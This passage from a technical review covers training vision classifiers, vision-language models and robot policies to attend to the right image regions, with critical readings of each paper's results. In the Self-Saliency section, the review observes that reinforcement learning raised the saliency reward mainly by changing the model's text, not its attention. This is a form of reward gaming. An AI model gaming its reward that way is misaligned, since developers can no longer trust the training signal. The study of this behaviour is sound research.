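| ImageNet-S, ResNet | 70.3 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

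A control scored highest in three of the six comparisons. On Saliency-Bench, the attribution loss and background swapping both averaged 59.8%, so the masks probably account for most of the gain there. The ResNet is an extreme case. Every method that used the masks raised its accuracy from 41% to 55–56%, so the gain can't be due to anything particular to one loss. Fine-tuning alone may also have been a weak baseline.

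The overall advantage of the attribution loss comes from the ViT and the ResNet on ImageNet-S. Its margin over the controls was largest for the ViT, but both controls left that network less accurate than plain fine-tuning did. The networks were tested on ordinary photographs, where the background still helps classification. A network that learned to ignore the background would score lower on them, so the comparison can't show which method best protects against a shortcut.

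Dembinsky and colleagues ran that kind of test on their pictures of clothing, where training on the clothing alone had beaten the attribution losses. They also tested whether each network could classify pictures showing only the clothing or only the shortcut. Training on the clothing alone shifted networks most reliably from the shortcut to the clothing when the shortcut was a coloured square or a typical background. It helped less against a colour cast, because the cut-out clothing still has the cast on it. On data without a shortcut, no method helped noticeably.

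The attribution losses improved gradient-based maps more than maps from occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which suggests that the maps changed more than the networks did. Dembinsky and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the shifted test images, so all the gains, including the small ones from attribution losses, appear somewhat larger than they would be in practice.

When a background matched the label in 95% of the training pictures, training on the clothing alone improved both accuracy and the model's reliance on the clothing. But it also made all six kinds of map less faithful, which left the model harder to explain.

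### One run with a screen-clicking agent

Chen and colleagues also tried their loss on AgentCPM-GUI, a model that takes an image of a phone's screen and generates written reasoning and a click. They collected 936 one-click tasks, each with a box around the correct button. The search for regions works as before, except that $F$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the words in the reasoning and the action.

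| Training | Successful clicks | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Screens blurred or masked outside the box | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Reward for clicking in or near the box | 87.7% | 76.9% |
| Attribution loss | 89.2% | 86.2% |

Each row is a single training run, and Chen and colleagues describe the study as a preliminary proof of concept. The percentages exactly match 55, 56, 57 and 58 successes out of 65, which suggests that the test had 65 tasks. If so, each method beat the one above it by one click. The reward is still interesting because it made the agent click more accurately while its map agreed less with the boxes.

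### Masks made by models

Drawing masks for many photographs takes a long time, so several groups use models to make them. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to list visible features of each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. GroundedSAM, which finds and outlines whatever a phrase describes, then marks these features in each photograph. Their work builds on RobustViT, a 2022 method that fine-tunes vision transformers with masks of whole objects.

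With $S$ for the marked pixels, $\bar S$ for the rest and map scores $a_i$ between 0 and 1, the attribution loss is

$$L_{\text{attr}} = -\frac{\lambda_1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\log a_i \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{i\in\bar S}\log(1-a_i)$$

The left half raises importance on the features, like PPCE, and the right half is a penalty on everything else. Another term keeps the network's answers close to those it gave before fine-tuning. Training used just 1,500 photographs, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes. Removing one part of the loss at a time shows what each contributed to the accuracy of a ViT:

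| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A, difficult photographs | ImageNet-R, art and cartoons | Objects in unusual places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5% | 16.1% | 33.8% | 33.4% |
| Full loss | 82.6% | 24.1% | 36.3% | 38.6% |
| No penalty | 82.5% | 19.1% | 35.1% | 34.9% |
| No raising | 81.3% | 24.1% | 34.4% | 38.6% |

On difficult photographs and on objects in unusual places, the penalty produced nearly all of the improvement, and the raising half of the loss added nothing. The raising half did help with art and cartoons, where backgrounds are often plain. Averaged over four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 8.0 points for the 500 classes that fine-tuning had left out and by 7.3 points for those it had included, so the networks did not just learn a rule for each class.

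Elisha and colleagues argue that marking features works better than marking whole objects. In their comparison, the ViT scored 26.1% on ImageNet-A with feature masks and 24.1% with object masks. But elsewhere in the paper they report both 24.1% and 27.8% for the same method on the same test, so a two-point difference means little. When GroundedSAM outlined the whole object from its class name, the results were nearly identical to those with human outlines, which helps anyone who can't afford annotators.

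A list of features generated by a language model can contain shortcuts. Elisha and colleagues count it as an advantage that water can help a model recognize a duck, but on the Waterbirds dataset, guidance should correct this reliance on water.

ALIGN, the method in *From Attribution to Action*, needs neither people nor a separate segmentation model. A small second network produces a soft mask $M$ for each image and learns by minimising

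$$L_{\text{mask}} = \big(p_y(x\odot M) - p_y(x\odot(1-M)) - 1\big)^2 + \lambda_1\lVert M\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 L_{\text{smooth}}$$

The classifier should be confident of the class when it receives the part of the image that the mask keeps, and uncertain when it receives the rest. The other terms keep the mask small and smooth. Training alternates between the two networks, and the classifier's Grad-CAM map has to match the latest mask. This loss does not distinguish a boat from the water around it. If the classifier recognises boats by the water, a mask that keeps the water satisfies the loss, and the next step trains the classifier to rely on the water even more.

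The results are accordingly uneven. The researchers trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another. On VLCS, four collections with the same five classes, ALIGN beat ordinary training in 8 of 12 such transfers. It raised accuracy from 90.0% to 96.6% in one transfer and lowered it from 73.4% to 65.8% in another. On Terra Incognita, photographs of wild animals from four locations, ALIGN beat ordinary training in 6 of 12 transfers and was the best of the five methods in only one.

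In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) took their target maps from WeCLIP+, which highlights the part of an image that matches a phrase. They first trained a small network until its map resembled the target, and then added the labels. On digits whose colours change between training and testing, accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 31.0% for CDEP and 0.1% for ordinary training. To favour shape over colour, they reduced each mask to a thin band along the digit's edge, which probably encouraged the network to learn outlines before it could learn colours.

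On Decoy MNIST the method reached 96.2%, below the 99.0% that Yang and colleagues list for the gradient penalty with exact masks. They generated the targets by specifying "corner", "patch" and "box" as background in WeCLIP+. This removes the need to draw masks by hand, but someone must still know what the shortcut is. They tested only on digits, so it remains unclear how well the approach works on photographs.

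Other systems need only a general instruction from a person. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025), a person specifies once per class what should matter, and a vision-language model turns this into corrections for individual images. The method starts with the images on which the classifier is most certain, on the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn and make a network confident. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses predicted masks without an attribution loss. One network separates objects from backgrounds, another fills the holes left in the backgrounds, and a program recombines objects and backgrounds at random. The method uses different thresholds to cut out objects and backgrounds, so uncertain pixels at the edge end up in neither.

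### Errors in the masks

General segmentation models don't identify which object a classifier should recognise. *From Attribution to Action* replaced ALIGN's learned masks with masks from Segment Anything (SAM), a widely used general segmentation model. On all four VLCS collections, accuracy was lower with the SAM masks than without any attribution loss. On one collection, accuracy was 80.3% without the loss, 77.7% with the SAM masks and 80.2% with the learned masks. On another, the corresponding figures were 81.8%, 79.7% and 82.5%. The paper's text nevertheless describes the SAM masks as an improvement.

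The paper also tries to prove that a good mask limits the damage from a change of background. For labels $y$ and outputs $f$ between −1 and 1, it claims that the mean squared error can't change by more than four times the change in the average output, provided the average of $y^2$ stays the same. This is false. Suppose $y$ is always 0 and the output is 0 on every old background, but 1 on half of the new ones and −1 on the other half. The average output stays at 0 while the error rises from 0 to 1. The argument works if it compares images one by one. If a new background changes the output for the same object from $f$ to $f'$, then

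$$\big|(f'-y)^2-(f-y)^2\big| = |f'-f|\,|f'+f-2y| \le 4\,|f'-f|$$

so a model that ignores the background is safe from such changes. If a mask leaves out part of the object, on the other hand, the model loses evidence that it could have used on familiar data.

Moderate errors of either kind may do little harm in practice. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests both on Waterbirds. Its method makes a vision-language model's representation of an image independent of the background, without using an attribution loss. Exact outlines gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.8%. Outlines widened by 15 pixels, which let in a margin of the original background, gave 90.4%, and shrunken outlines that cut off beaks and tails gave 90.5%. With the widened outlines, accuracy varied by 1.7 points between runs, which is more than the 1.4-point drop.

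## Directing attention in vision-language models and robots, 2018 to 2026

A classifier that names the bird in a picture can be trained with a single mask of the bird, but a model that answers questions about the picture needs a different mask for each question, which makes annotation expensive. Zhang, Niebles and Soto (2018), in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining*, made such masks from existing annotations. They used Visual Genome, a collection of about 108,000 photographs with boxes around objects and short descriptions of regions. For each question and answer, a program selected the region whose description shared the most nouns and verbs with the pair, along with the boxes around any objects the pair mentioned. It found matches for about 700,000 of a million questions.

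The attribution loss was the KL divergence between these targets and the network's attention, and its weight fell from 1 to 0 during training. In one network, the rank correlation with human attention maps rose from 0.28 to 0.52, not far below the correlation of 0.62 between different people's maps. Accuracy barely changed, going from 62.27% to 62.24%. When Zhang and colleagues kept the weight at 1, the correlation reached 0.58 but accuracy fell to 60.5%. Two newer networks each gained 0.14 points of accuracy. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied HINT's ranking loss to attention weights, attention also became more human-like, but the answers did not improve.

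### How words attend to image patches

Those networks computed their attention to the image in one place, whereas current vision-language models compute it in dozens of layers. These models divide the image into a grid of patches, and a vision encoder turns each patch into a vector. An adapter converts the vectors into visual tokens, which have the same form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes visual tokens and words as one sequence, and for each word it writes, it distributes attention over everything earlier in the sequence. The weights on the visual tokens, arranged on the grid, form an attribution map. There is a separate map for each combination of word, layer and attention head.

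In vision-language models, most of the attention goes to text. In *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025) measured the attention from the answer's last token, averaged over all layers. The picture received 10.9% of it in LLaVA-1.5 and 2.3% in Qwen2.5-VL.

The attention that an image does get often falls on uninformative patches. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) cites earlier work on sinks, which are patches that attract attention regardless of the text, apparently because a few numbers in their internal vectors are unusually large. A likely reason models develop sinks is that attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to place weight somewhere even when nothing is relevant.

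Berger and colleagues also found a bias towards the border of the picture. They ran four models on 1,800 questions and divided each area's share of the visual attention by its share of the patches. A ratio of 1 means that an area received attention in proportion to its size. The last row applies a similar calculation to boxes that people drew around the relevant regions.

| | Border patches | All other patches | Highest single patch |
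|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | 6.64, top left corner |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.29, bottom left corner |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | 7.79, top right corner |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | 3.86, top right corner |
| Human boxes | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.87, away from the border |

InternVL uses a 16 by 16 grid of patches. The 60 patches on the border make up 23% of the 256 but get about 28% of the visual attention. This bias is moderate across the whole border but strong in individual corners.

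A patch with a large attention weight can still have little influence on the answer, because the attention layer multiplies that weight by a vector from the patch, and the vector may be small or unrelated to the answer. Training that moves attention off a sink could therefore change the attention map a lot while barely affecting the answer.

### A target map for every layer

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki fine-tuned models with a target map $P$ for each training example. The patches that contain the evidence get the highest values, their neighbours get smaller ones, and the map sums to one. The evidence is the patches with the crossings when the task is to count how often a red and a blue line cross, and the patches along the line when the task is to decide whether it connects two labelled nodes. When a photograph has a box around an object, they mark only the patches along the middle of the box,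 which leaves out much of the background inside it.

On the model's side, they take the attention from the last answer token to the visual tokens in layer $l$, rescale it to sum to one, and average it over the heads. With $Q^{(l)}$ for the result, the KL attention loss is

$$L_{\text{attr}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q^{(l)}_i}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. They add it to the usual loss for predicting the next token, with a weight of 1.

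Because of the rescaling, the loss redistributes attention within the picture but does not correct the low total attention the picture receives, even though that low total was one of the reasons Esmaeilkhani and Latecki gave for introducing the loss. Suppose the last token gives 2% of its attention to the picture and a quarter of that to the only target patch. After rescaling, the target patch has 0.25, and the loss is $-\log 0.25 = 1.39$. Moving the whole 2% to the target patch reduces the loss to zero and leaves the other 98% on the text.

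The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in per cent. In the grid task, the model must name the position of a red cell on a 24 by 24 grid, and in the last task, the position of an object in a photograph.

| Task | Before training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the KL attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting crossings (0 to 5) | 47.6 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
| Tracing lines (yes or no) | 49.6 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
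| Red cell on a grid | 6.1 | 28.6 | 44.9 |
| Objects in photographs | 16.8 | 26.3 | 35.8 |

The loss raised LLaVA-1.5's scores on the same tasks by between 6.6 and 20.4 points, but the absolute scores are still modest. Random guessing would score 50% on line tracing and about 4.5% on the grid, where any position within three cells of the right one counts as correct. The untrained model was hardly better than guessing on the grid.

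In the two line tasks, the target map shows the model where the lines cross, which an answer such as "3" does not. In the two pointing tasks, the answer is already the location, so the map adds almost no information, yet the gains were at least as large. The loss seems to help there because it presents the same information in a form that is easier to learn from a small dataset. That would also explain the small gain on RefCOCO, a large dataset in which the model has to draw a box around a described object. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 90.7% on its validation set, and adding the loss raised this to 91.5%.

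Some of the benefit of the loss carried over to a kind of picture the model had not been fine-tuned on. A model fine-tuned on photographs scored 19.3% on the grid when trained with the loss and 11.2% when trained without it. Fine-tuning on the grid without the loss slightly lowered accuracy on photographs, from 16.8% to 16.1%, while fine-tuning with the loss raised it to 22.0%.

When the task was counting crossings, applying the loss to all layers gave 70.2%, to the last layer alone 65.4%, and to four middle layers 63.0%, barely above the 62.6% without the loss. The loss's weight mattered less than the choice of layers, with every value from 0.25 to 1.5 giving at least 67%.

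Mahajan, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Guided Alignment in Efficient Vision-Language Models*, chose a different loss for a small model with a billion parameters. They had found that in one existing small model, the internal vectors of a picture and a text were almost equally similar whether or not the text described the picture. They therefore added layers in which the text attends only to the picture, and trained their attention to match masks that SAM produced for a given phrase. Their loss comes from the Dice score, a measure of overlap. For a mask $m$ of $k$ patches and attention $a$ that sums to one, it can be rewritten as

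$$-\log\frac{2\sum_i m_i a_i}{k+1} = -\log\sum_i m_i a_i + \log\frac{k+1}{2}$$

The last term does not depend on the model, so minimizing this loss amounts to raising the share of attention inside the mask. Unlike the KL loss, it does not specify how the model should divide its attention among the marked patches.

### Rewarding the map in reinforcement learning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, based part of the score on a saliency map. A response gets one point for a correct answer, one for the right format, and up to one more for its energy score, which is the share of its saliency map that lies inside a human-annotated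 box.

Because the reward is a number attached to a finished response, training needs no derivative of the map, but unlike the KL loss, it acts on attention only indirectly. It makes the model more likely to write responses whose maps scored well, and the attention behind a given text changes only as a side effect.

Gong and colleagues wanted a map of what contributed to each word, which attention weights alone do not show. If $\alpha^{l,h}_p$ is the weight on patch $p$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, $z^{l-1}_p$ the patch's vector from the layer below, $W_{l,h}$ the matrix that the head applies to it, and $u$ the vector that turns the final result into a score for the chosen word, the contribution of the patch is

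$$c_p = \sum_{l,h}\alpha^{l,h}_p\,\big\langle W_{l,h}\,z^{l-1}_p,\ u\big\rangle$$

An attention sink with a large weight gets a high score only if the vector it passes on supports the word. Negative contributions count as zero. The calculation leaves out indirect effects, but in deletion tests the map did about as well as, or better than, methods that need more computation.

The next step is to follow the path from the image through the reasoning to the answer. Suppose the answer gives an attention weight of 0.5 to the first word of the reasoning and 0.1 to the second. The first word gives 0.08 to patch A and 0.02 to patch B, and the second gives 0.01 to A and 0.05 to B. Multiplying along each path and adding up gives

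$$\text{A: } 0.5\times0.08+0.1\times0.01 = 0.041, \qquad \text{B: } 0.5\times0.02+0.1\times0.05 = 0.015$$

These products replace the attention weights in the formula for $c_p$. A response gets no credit for drawing its answer directly from the picture without going through its stated reasoning.

This only approximates the real path. Gong and colleagues multiply weights from the same layer, but information a reasoning word takes from the picture in one layer reaches the answer only in later layers.

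Qwen2.5-VL was first fine-tuned on worked examples, then trained with the rewards on 8,080 questions. On test questions, the share of the map inside the box rose from 19.3% in the original 7-billion-parameter model to 30.1%. The same training without the saliency reward reached 25.3%, so the saliency reward accounts for less than half of the increase.

The saliency reward raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 67.1 to 68.6. More than half of that gain came from SalBench, which tests whether a model can identify how one object in a picture differs from the rest. A model rewarded only for its map, not for correct answers, averaged 68.0. Gong and colleagues report that adding noise inside the boxes lowered the trained model's accuracy more than the original model's. This suggests that the trained model relies more on those regions, although the initial fine-tuning may have contributed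 to the difference. Gong and colleagues did not train with random boxes, and Esmaeilkhani and Latecki did not try random maps, so neither method has been tested against the control that HINT failed.

### Regions from the model's own reasoning

Berger and colleagues argue that a model should attend to whatever it is writing about, rather than to a single region that a person has boxed, because more than one line of reasoning may lead to the correct answer. Their method, Self-Saliency, splits the model's reasoning into sentences and keeps those that describe something in the picture, such as "there is a red car on the left". A separate model, Grounding-DINO, then draws boxes around the objects each sentence mentions.

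For a sentence $s$ whose boxes cover the patches $u_s$, the score is

$$\phi(s) = \frac{\frac{1}{|u_s|}\sum_{p\in u_s} a_s(p)}{\max_p a_s(p)}$$

where $a_s(p)$ is the attention to patch $p$, averaged over the words of the sentence. It comes from two heads in layer 22 of the model's 36 layers. Berger and colleagues chose these heads because their scores correlated most strongly with correct answers before training.

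Suppose a picture has four patches with attention of 0.10, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and the first is an empty corner. If the model writes about a cup in the third patch, the score is 0.03/0.10 = 0.3. Increasing the attention on the cup to 0.05 would raise the score to 0.5. But the model could also leave its attention unchanged and write about the table, which covers the second and third patches. Their average attention is 0.045, so the score would be 0.045/0.10 = 0.45.

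Berger and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on nearly the same questions as Gong and colleagues, with a weight of 0.4 on the new reward. They tested it on 25 benchmarks because three earlier papers on steering attention had used only 3, 10 and 11, and only one benchmark appeared in all three. The table shows the average and some of the largest gains and losses. The second and third columns are for models with the same initial fine-tuning as Self-Saliency.

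| Benchmark | Original model | No saliency reward | Saliency-R1 | Self-Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 25 | 61.1 | 63.5 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
| SalBench, odd one out | 43.3 | 59.8 | 62.7 | 64.7 |
| MathVision, mathematics | 29.6 | 37.5 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| MME-RealWorld, detailed photographs | 63.7 | 66.7 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| V*, finding small objects | 84.3 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 82.7 |
| MathVerse, mathematics | 34.4 | 52.8 | 49.5 | 50.9 |
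| MMK12, school subjects | 68.2 | 62.3 | 61.1 | 62.0 |
| DailyClue, everyday clues | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 | 31.2 |
| HallusionBench, illusions and hallucinations | 63.2 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 55.7 |

Self-Saliency had the best score on nine benchmarks, more than any of the other six models. It did better than the model without a saliency reward on 16 benchmarks and worse on 9, and better than Saliency-R1 on 14 and worse on 11. It scored lowest of the seven models on HallusionBench and DailyClue, but narrowly highest on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not there. Some of the losses began during the initial fine-tuning, which lowered the MMK12 score from 68.2 to 63.1.

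An average gain of 0.8 points is small, and the published error bars cover only the choice of test questions, not differences between training runs. The gain also depends on how the score is calculated, since dividing by the average attention instead of the maximum gave 63.2, slightly worse than no saliency reward. Saliency-R1's human-drawn boxes raised the average by only 0.1 points in this comparison, compared with 1.5 in Gong and colleagues' own tests on an older model and fewer benchmarks. Berger and colleagues had tuned the weight of their own reward but not the weight of Saliency-R1's.

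Berger and colleagues then checked whether training had changed the attention or the text. The average response fell from 230 tokens to 150, and the sentences referred to larger regions. To measure attention separately, they ran the models from before and after the reinforcement learning on the same 200 texts, half of them written by each model. In the two rewarded heads, the share of attention in the regions mentioned was 46.2% both before and after. Averaged over all heads in the layer, it rose from 61.2% to 62.1%, a statistically significant but tiny increase.

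The model had therefore earned most of the extra reward by changing what it wrote, as one would expect from reinforcement learning that scores finished texts. The higher benchmark scores are still real, but better attention is unlikely to explain them. Similarly, the screen-clicking agent had clicked more accurately after training with a reward, even though its map agreed less with the boxes.

Two controls tested whether the regions had to come from the reasoning. One rewarded attention to a fixed rectangle in the centre of the picture, which should be enough if the benefit came only from moving attention away from the corners. The other used Grounding-DINO to locate the objects named in the question. Their average scores were 63.4 and 63.3, no better than without a saliency reward.

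The content of the regions evidently matters, but both controls also differ from Self-Saliency in fixing the region before the model writes anything, so the model can't change the region by writing about something else. Both would therefore also fail if the gain came from shorter reasoning about things that are easy to locate. Rewarding each sentence for regions taken from a different sentence would be a closer test.

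### Labels from changing the picture

Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, use experiments to define the right region. A segmentation model divides the picture into about seven regions, and an image generator repaints one region at a time so that the correct answer should no longer hold. Two large vision-language models, the judges, then answer the question again. The region whose repainting most lowers a judge's support for the correct answer is added to that judge's label, and the search continues until no further region makes enough difference. The final label is the area both judges selected, provided repainting it affects them both.

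This produced 2,019 labels from 5,000 questions. Jojic and colleagues compared these labels with boxes from three vision-language models, using each set in three kinds of training. The first adds a loss on the attention of the answer token. The second trains the model to reproduce the internal vectors of the labelled region before it answers. The third trains it to draw a box and process an enlarged crop. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new questions from the same dataset, averaged over three runs, and the overlap (IoU) of each kind of label with human masks on 50 questions.

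| Source of the labels | Attention loss | Internal vectors | Box and crop | Overlap with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No region labels | 82.3 | 79.6 | 74.6 | – |
| VisCoT | 80.8 | 75.7 | 73.0 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.0 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 0.38 |
| Molmo2 | 83.0 | 78.1 | 75.7 | 0.63 |
| Intervention | 85.8 | 79.8 | 75.8 | 0.74 |

Only the labels from interventions beat training without labels in all three columns, though by 0.2 points in the second. Labels from two of the other sources made the model worse in all three, so wrong region labels can do harm. With the attention loss, the intervention labels also raised accuracy on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, from 68.3% to 70.8%, and on two other outside tests by less than half a point.

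Jojic and colleagues attribute the advantage to labels that mark what a model's answer depends on, which may differ from what people find relevant. A simpler explanation may be that the intervention labels worked best because they were the most accurate. In all three kinds of training, the sources rank in the same order as their overlap with human masks, shown in the last column. Training on human masks would help separate the two explanations, but Jojic and colleagues did not include it. The overlap figures also favour their method somewhat, because the 50 questions were ones for which it had found a label.

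Like the deletion test, intervention can miss redundant evidence, and the search may then end without a label. Repainting can add evidence as well as remove it. For questions about how many objects a picture contained, the method sometimes marked the empty background, because the image generator could put more objects there. For questions about whether an object casts a shadow, it sometimes marked only the object. If both judges rely on the same shortcut, the label will include it.

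### Robots trained towards human gaze

Attention losses can also be tested on robots, where attending to the wrong object has physical consequences. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. For *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded 12,000 demonstrations in which people controlled robot arms while watching the robot's camera images on a screen. An eye tracker logged where they looked.

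The robot has three cameras, but its operator sees only one view at a time. Pani and colleagues used depth measurements and matching details in the images to locate the point the operator was looking at in the other views. This worked 71% and 79% of the time for the two wrist cameras. When it failed, they used the centre of the image as the target. The attribution loss was the KL divergence between the gaze and the instruction's attention to the image patches, in the last layer that combines the instruction and the image. The robot needs no eye tracker after training.

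Over 18 tasks with 100 attempts each, the success rate rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, with gains on every task. Half of the attempts included changes such as new positions or unfamiliar objects nearby, and the success rate on these rose by 10 points, about as much as on the others. The loss also raised the success rate of a second robot model, OpenVLA, from 45.2% to 55.7% on six tasks.

On six tasks, Pani and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$ of the loss and replaced the gaze with other targets:

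| Attention target | Weight $\lambda$ | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.5% |
| Human gaze | 0.001 | 73.5% |
| Human gaze | 0.01 | 58.0% |
| Human gaze | 10 | 38.0% |
| Gaze predicted by a program | – | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | – | 55.5% |
| All patches equally | – | 49.5% |

A weight of 0.01 was already too strong, although the paper emphasises the harm from a weight of 10. It lowered success on four of the six tasks and left the average slightly below training without gaze. This may be because a robot also has to attend to things that people don't look at, such as its own gripper. The paper reports no results for weights below 0.001, so the best value may be lower still. The headline gain may also be slightly overstated, since the six tasks in this comparison improved by an average of 14 points and the other twelve by 8.8.

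The lower rows are a form of random-annotation control. Here, unlike on VQA-CP, the wrong targets made the model worse, so the content of the maps mattered. Predicted gaze gave more than half of the gain without any eye tracking, so real gaze was not essential. The poor result for the centre of the image suggests that the default target for the wrist cameras did some harm, and that better matching between views could improve the results further.

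### Supervising the patches instead of the attention

In October 2026, the developers of the KL attention loss proposed an alternative to attention weights. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, call attention an indirect and often unstable explanation, because it varies between layers and heads and collects on sinks. They look instead at what the vector of each patch contains. A language model has an output vector $u_t$ for every word $t$, which it multiplies by its final internal vector to decide how likely that word is. The relevance of patch $v$ to the word is the cosine of the angle between $u_t$ and the patch's own final vector $h_v$:

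$$R(t,v) = \frac{\langle u_t, h_v\rangle}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert h_v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of the vectors. For example, an empty corner might have a vector of length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with "cat", while a patch on the cat has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. If the vector for "cat", $u_t$, has length 1, the dot product is 2 for the corner and 0.8 for the cat, so a map of dot products would highlight the corner, whereas a map of cosines would correctly highlight the cat.

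The attribution loss acts on the angle $\alpha_v$ between the two vectors. With $S$ for the patches on the object, $\bar S$ for the others and a margin $m$ of 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees, it is

$$g(\alpha) = \frac{\cos m - \cos(\alpha+m)}{\cos m + 1}, \qquad L_{\text{attr}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{v\in S} g(\alpha_v) + \frac{1}{|\bar S|}\sum_{v\in\bar S}\big(1-g(\alpha_v)\big)$$

For a patch on the cat, $g$ is 0.72 when the vectors are at right angles and falls to zero when they point the same way. Without the margin, the gradient would shrink as the angle approached zero. For background patches, the loss is zero only at 151 degrees, so it trains them to point away from "cat", although a right angle would be enough to make them unrelated to the word.

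Even without training, the cosine maps located objects well. On RefCOCO, the masks from Qwen2.5-VL had an IoU of 66.2% with the correct outlines, compared with 63.2% for a map of word probabilities computed from the same vectors. Using the maps to guide a segmentation model raised these figures to 77.4% and 71.3%. Training with the loss made the maps sharper, including for kinds of object absent from the training data, and did not reduce general question-answering performance.

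These results show where the model can locate an object, but not what its answer depends on. No later layer uses the patches' final vectors, so they don't affect the prediction of the next word. A patch can therefore match "cat" perfectly without having influenced the answer. Training on these vectors can affect the answer only by changing the earlier layers that produce them.
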